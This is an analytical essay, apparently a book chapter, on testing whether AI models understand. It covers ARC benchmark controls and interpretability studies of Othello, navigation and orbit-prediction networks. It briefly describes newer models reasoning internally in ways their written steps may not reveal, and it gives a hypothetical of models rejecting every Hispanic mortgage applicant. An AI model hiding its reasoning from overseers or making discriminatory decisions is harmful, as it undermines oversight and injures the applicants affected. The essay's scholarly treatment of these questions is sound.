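ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has not called Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover a small part of that. They have fixed rules, so the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal that a player can reach, whereas a new job or a friendship has neither fixed rules nor a definite goal. ARC Prize designs its tests to find things that people can do and machines can't, so a perfect score shows only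 that a machine has closed one such gap.

### Whether controls demand human strategies

A critic could say that models lose credit in the ConceptARC study for not thinking like people. More than one rule can fit a puzzle's examples, and the "intended" rule is the one the human designers had in mind. Beger and colleagues agree that unintended rules aren't wrong, and say that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes welcome, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

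This objection is right about the word "intended", but it doesn't justify every unintended rule. Claude's rule for the middle color fails when someone recolors the row. A researcher can check for that, without asking whether the rule is humanlike, by changing only the color codes and seeing whether the model still succeeds. If it does, it deserves credit for its method, however strange. The team's preliminary experiments on Chollet's own puzzles suggest that models do depend on the standard codes. A full study of this kind would be better evidence than sorting rules by hand, because it would measure how well the model's method generalizes rather than how closely it resembles ours.

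Millière and Rathkopf make a related complaint about the distinction between performance and competence. Psychologists who study people use it both to question successes and to excuse failures, but researchers who study language models use it almost only to question successes. The ConceptARC study is a welcome exception, since its results with pictures count in the models' favor. Millière and Rathkopf recommend relying on evidence rather than on a general rule for crediting or doubting the models, and they quote the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism."

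### When the next model passes

The other common objection is that controls go out of date, because later models pass the variations that earlier ones failed. On the standard harness, the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% with GPT-5.5 to 62.7% with Astra. A critic who keeps proposing new variations can seem to be avoiding the conclusion that models understand. Mitchell has heard a version of this objection, that her negative results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She answers that speculation about future models is no reason to reject facts about present ones.

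She is right about that, but the facts are about particular models. Researchers tried the altered alphabets on GPT-3 and its early successors, and the five-part test on five models that came before Astra. None of these results is evidence that Astra would fail. Passing the same tests would count in Astra's favor to the extent that the rival explanation had predicted failure.

How much passing would count also depends on how the model did it. Once researchers publish a variation, developers can train a model on it, and success may then show only the effect of that training. The five-part test's 50 new puzzles are public, so they will be a more reliable test of models trained before their release than of models trained after it. An unpublished variation avoids this problem only the first time it is used.

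Passing many controls can't rule out every alternative explanation, and Pfungst didn't rule out every alternative either. He proposed one explanation, showed that it predicted when Hans would fail, and used it to make the horse give any answer he chose. Critics of a model that passes every control should try to do the same. If they claim that the model uses a shortcut, they should be able to name the shortcut and build a test that a model relying on it would fail. If repeated attempts to do this fail, it becomes more likely that the model has the ability, and critics who can't name any result that would change their minds are no longer testing a hypothesis.

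## Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a model's process directly rather than infer it from the model's answers. Mechanistic interpretability research identifies what a network's internal states represent and which computations produce its outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can record every number in it, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a large model has billions of them and none is labeled.

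Grzankowski thinks this is the right way to study intelligence in machines. His positive argument can be put like this:

1. Whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior.
2. An intelligent process is flexible, and it handles symbols at least partly because of what they mean.
3. Researchers can find out whether a model's process is like this by examining its internal states.
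4. So they should examine those states, and not only the model's answers.

Block's lookup table and Grzankowski's point about mimics both support premise 1. Grzankowski doesn't offer premise 2 as a definition, and says he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. A model that met both requirements would show what he calls a real spark of intelligence, which is less than being intelligent in general.

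### Handling symbols because of what they mean

Grzankowski uses "flexibility" to mean the ability to learn and to cope with cases that no script covers. He thinks language models have already made important progress on this. Sensitivity to meaning is harder to explain, because it isn't obvious how a meaning could cause anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means love. The glass breaks because of the pitch, and would break whatever the word meant.

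Dretske's solution starts with correlation. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when fruit is overhead. If the animal gets food by reaching up whenever the state occurs, learning will strengthen the link between the state and the reaching. The state now causes reaching because it indicates fruit. According to Dretske, it has come to represent fruit, and what it represents helps explain what the animal does.

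A thermostat similarly has a metal strip that bends when the room cools and turns on the boiler. The strip has this effect because an engineer chose it as an indicator of temperature, so its meaning depends on the engineer's intentions. The animal's internal indicator got its effect through learning instead.

Grzankowski thinks training could do the same for a language model. Training strengthens whatever internal states lead to better predictions, and nobody decides in advance what those states should stand for. He therefore thinks models may show real sparks of intelligence, although he rejects the Microsoft team's evidence for them.

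### A right answer from a simple recipe

His first example of the method has a disappointing result. The task is to finish a sentence about John and Mary going to the shops, which breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, correctly adds "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this answer to a small part of the network that follows a simple recipe:

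1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Grzankowski calls this "a dumb process". He thinks someone who understood the sentence might use the information that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves, neither of which the recipe uses.

Part of his case is that the recipe looks like mechanical pattern matching. That is a poor reason on its own, because any process looks mechanical in small enough steps, including what a person's neurons do with the same sentence. The better reason is that the recipe doesn't depend on who gave what to whom. In "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary thanked John and gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the recipe leaves no name to output, but a person would easily answer "John". GPT-2 Small might have some other way to complete this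 sentence, but knowing the recipe lets researchers pick it out as the next one to test.

### The Othello network

Grzankowski's more hopeful example is a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so the list of squares played so far doesn't directly show which moves are legal.

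Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules, a picture of the board or the colors of the discs. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether the model was just reproducing games from its training data, the researchers trained another one without any game that began on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%.

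The researchers then looked for a board inside the network, in three steps:

1. **Decode the board.** They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time.
2. **Change the activity.** They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported something different there, for example black instead of white.
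3. **Check the predictions.** They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The second step repeatedly replaces the activations $x$ with

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $B'$ is the altered board, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the activations, $L$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each adjustment brings the probe's reading closer to the altered board. The researchers had to do this in several successive layers of the network, because later layers could otherwise restore the original disc from the record of moves.

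The test used 1,000 positions that can arise in a legal game and 1,000 that can't. A mistake is either a legal move the network failed to predict or an illegal move it predicted.

| Altered positions | Average mistakes if the change had no effect | Average mistakes after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The predictions changed to fit the altered board almost perfectly. The impossible positions are especially good evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network couldn't have remembered what usually comes next.

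### Why decoding is not enough

The first step alone would have been much weaker evidence. The position on the board follows from the list of moves, so a powerful probe might compute it even if the network does not. Li and colleagues tested this by training a probe on a network with random parameters. That probe was wrong about 25% of the time, so training had made the board much easier to read from the network. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, just as a person's accent may reveal where they grew up even though they don't use that fact to speak. Changing the activations tests whether the network uses the information.

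*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that interpretability methods, even some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The Othello experiment does well by this standard because the researchers predicted which particular moves would appear and disappear.

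In a follow-up, Nanda and colleagues clarified what the network represents. Li's team had needed a fairly complex probe because a linear one, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time. Millière and Buckner explain that the network records whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc therefore switches categories every turn, so a fixed weighted sum can't track its color. Linear probes worked once researchers looked for the right categories, and a simple linear change to the activations was enough to alter the predicted moves. Millière and Buckner take this to show that the represented board causally determines the network's output.

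Other researchers have found similar results in networks of different sizes. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a network with half as many layers responded to such changes about as well as a full-sized one. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained larger models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that the models learn the layout of the board.

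If Li's team is right, Grzankowski says, training has produced a state that guides the network's predictions because of what that state stands for, and this is what it takes to establish a real spark of intelligence. He doesn't go so far as to call the network an intelligent Othello player.

The result also bears on the octopus argument because the network, like the octopus, received only signals, yet it recovered the structure of what they were about. It remains unclear whether the network's internal states refer to a board. Grzankowski allows that they may represent only something abstract, since the network has never had contact with a physical board.

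### Good routes from a bad map

A network can give excellent answers and contain decodable information about its domain without having a coherent model of it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For new trips, it gave the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could decode the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

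The researchers then tested whether the network treated two trips alike once they had reached the same corner and had the same destination, since the same turns should be possible from there on. They also forced the network to take detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with another legal one.

| Network trained on | Intersection decoded correctly | Same situation treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
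|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Random routes | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes nearly always failed once there were detours. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

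Checking whether the next turn is legal misses these faults because legal turns can be easy to find. In the researchers' example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

They also tested two of Li's Othello networks. When different move lists led to the same board, the network trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time, while the one trained on tournament games almost never did. The tournament network also made illegal moves in 95% of games when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones. Yet Li's team had decoded the board from that network too, with an error rate of about 9%. The evidence for a coherent board is therefore strong for the random-game network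 but poor for the tournament one, probably because random games cover many more kinds of position than expert games do.

These results challenge Grzankowski as well as people who trust good scores. Networks with similar accuracy behaved very differently when conditions changed, which supports his view that the process matters. But the new tests used only inputs and outputs, and in this case they found a fault that a probe of the network's internal states had missed.

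### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned why they move that way. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

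$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the network's answers, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even include the distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

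Vafa and colleagues also retrained some Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the boards they produced still implied the right legal moves. They conclude that these networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the next move. This is compatible with Li's result, since a network may use a representation of the board to predict moves without drawing on it fully for a new task. In Grzankowski's terms, such a network would have some sensitivity to meaning but little flexibility.

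The failure with gravity may have had a more ordinary cause. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code. The network had to learn which intervals were close together, and it never fully did. Liu's team gave their networks ordinary coordinates and added small errors during training to teach the networks to recover from their own mistakes.

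The quantities they could then decode depended on how many past positions a network could use. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit. When a network could use only the last two positions, which are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, they could decode the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$). When it could use 100 positions, the force was harder to decode ($R^2 \approx 0.9$), but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit were easy ($R^2 \approx 0.998$). Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who discovered that planets move in ellipses.

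These labels are based only on decoding. Nobody changed the force represented inside the network to see whether the predicted path changed accordingly, so the evidence is weaker than Li's. But it does show that the original failure was not a limit on what this kind of network can learn. Here too, the score would be misleading, because the Keplerian network made the better long-range predictions.

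### Which mechanisms count

If both labels are correct, researchers know how each network predicts orbits, but they still have to decide whether either one understands them. Liu and colleagues think real scientific understanding requires the underlying law. That seems too strict for understanding in general, since astronomers who knew Kepler's laws before Newton surely understood something about how planets move. The Newtonian network has the better claim to understanding on a causal-model account, but on an ability account the answer depends on what else each network can do, such as predicting what happens when a comet passes close by.

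Dretske's theory gives Grzankowski a way to decide which mechanisms count, but it is too permissive. BERT, for example, succeeded on the argument test without understanding the arguments. Some state inside BERT presumably indicated the word "not", and training strengthened that state's effect because it led to right answers. By Dretske's standard, the state seems to represent the word and to affect BERT's answers because of what it represents.

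Grzankowski can reply that BERT represented the wrong thing. He says much the same about GPT-2 Small, which he thinks may represent repeated words without being competent with indirect objects. But then he needs to say, for each subject, what a system that understands it would represent. This is easy for Othello. He says the answer for the sentence about John and Mary depends on research that linguists are still doing. Nobody has anything close to a complete answer for medicine or friendship.

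The mechanism a model uses can matter even if we have no theory of understanding. Grzankowski imagines two models that reject every Hispanic American who applies for a mortgage. One responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly. The other represents ethnicity and uses it to decide. A bank should shut down both, but he thinks only the second is implementing racism.

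### From Othello to large language models

The Othello network has a vocabulary of 60 moves, and researchers knew to look for the state of the board inside it. Later studies used larger models, but those models still had to represent only 64 squares. A model that answers questions about law, chemistry and other people's feelings has no single equivalent of the board for researchers to decode.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested some general-purpose language models, but examined only their answers. The researchers gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one possible arrangement. The researchers then gave it pairs of differently worded clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked which further statements were possible. Its answers were consistent for only 21% of the arrangements tested. The best model, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored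 53%. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Researchers have developed better tools for large models since then. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method of reading concepts from a model's middle layers, which more reliably finds the intermediate steps in its reasoning. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Nile reaches the sea might represent "Egypt" before answering "Cairo". Anthropic also reports that Claude has an internal workspace for material that doesn't appear in its output, and that researchers have trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Such tools could help distinguish a model that works through a problem from one that recognizes a familiar answer. But a readable translation only decodes the activity. To test whether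 the model uses the decoded information, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changed too, for example from Cairo to Khartoum when they replaced Egypt with Sudan.

These tools don't fully explain how a model works, and a complete account has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now focuses more on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

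Neither team has given up on looking inside models. Lindsey says the need is growing, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A model's written steps may therefore become a less useful guide to how it reached an answer.

Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one famous example, a neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on flaws in that network's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but after ordinary design improvements, at least 99% did. The essay's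 working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, researchers have a much better starting point, though they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

Grzankowski's proposal doesn't depend on a complete account of how a model works. Li's team didn't have to explain every connection in a network to show that it used an internal representation of a board. But each such result supports a claim about only one ability, so establishing general intelligence this way would require similar results for many abilities. There are far fewer results of this kind than benchmark scores.

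### Whether inspection is necessary

People credit one another with understanding without examining anyone's brain, so refusing to credit a machine until someone has examined its activations seems to apply the double standard that Chen and colleagues complain about in *Nature*. On Grzankowski's view, we already have background knowledge about other people's brains, and inspecting a model would give us comparable knowledge about it. This is a good reason to inspect models, but it doesn't make inspection a condition of understanding, because other evidence could also provide that knowledge.

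In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, a high score on an ordinary test raised belief that a language model understands from 50% to 66%, or odds of 1.9 to 1. Suppose that researchers then find an internal model of the subject, show that it controls the answers, and judge this finding five times as likely if the language model understands as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. A new behavioral test with the same likelihood ratio would have raised the odds by the same amount.

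Inspection is necessary only with a perfect mimic like Blockhead, whose behavior would not give it away but whose lookup table would be obvious to anyone who opened it up. With real models, inspection is more often useful because it is quicker than testing behavior, or because it suggests what to test next. For example, when GPT-5 diagnosed patients from an image and a list of options, changing the options and the images left some doubt about how much it had relied on each. Someone with access to its activations could change whatever represents a shadow on the X-ray, leave the options alone, and see whether the diagnosis changed.
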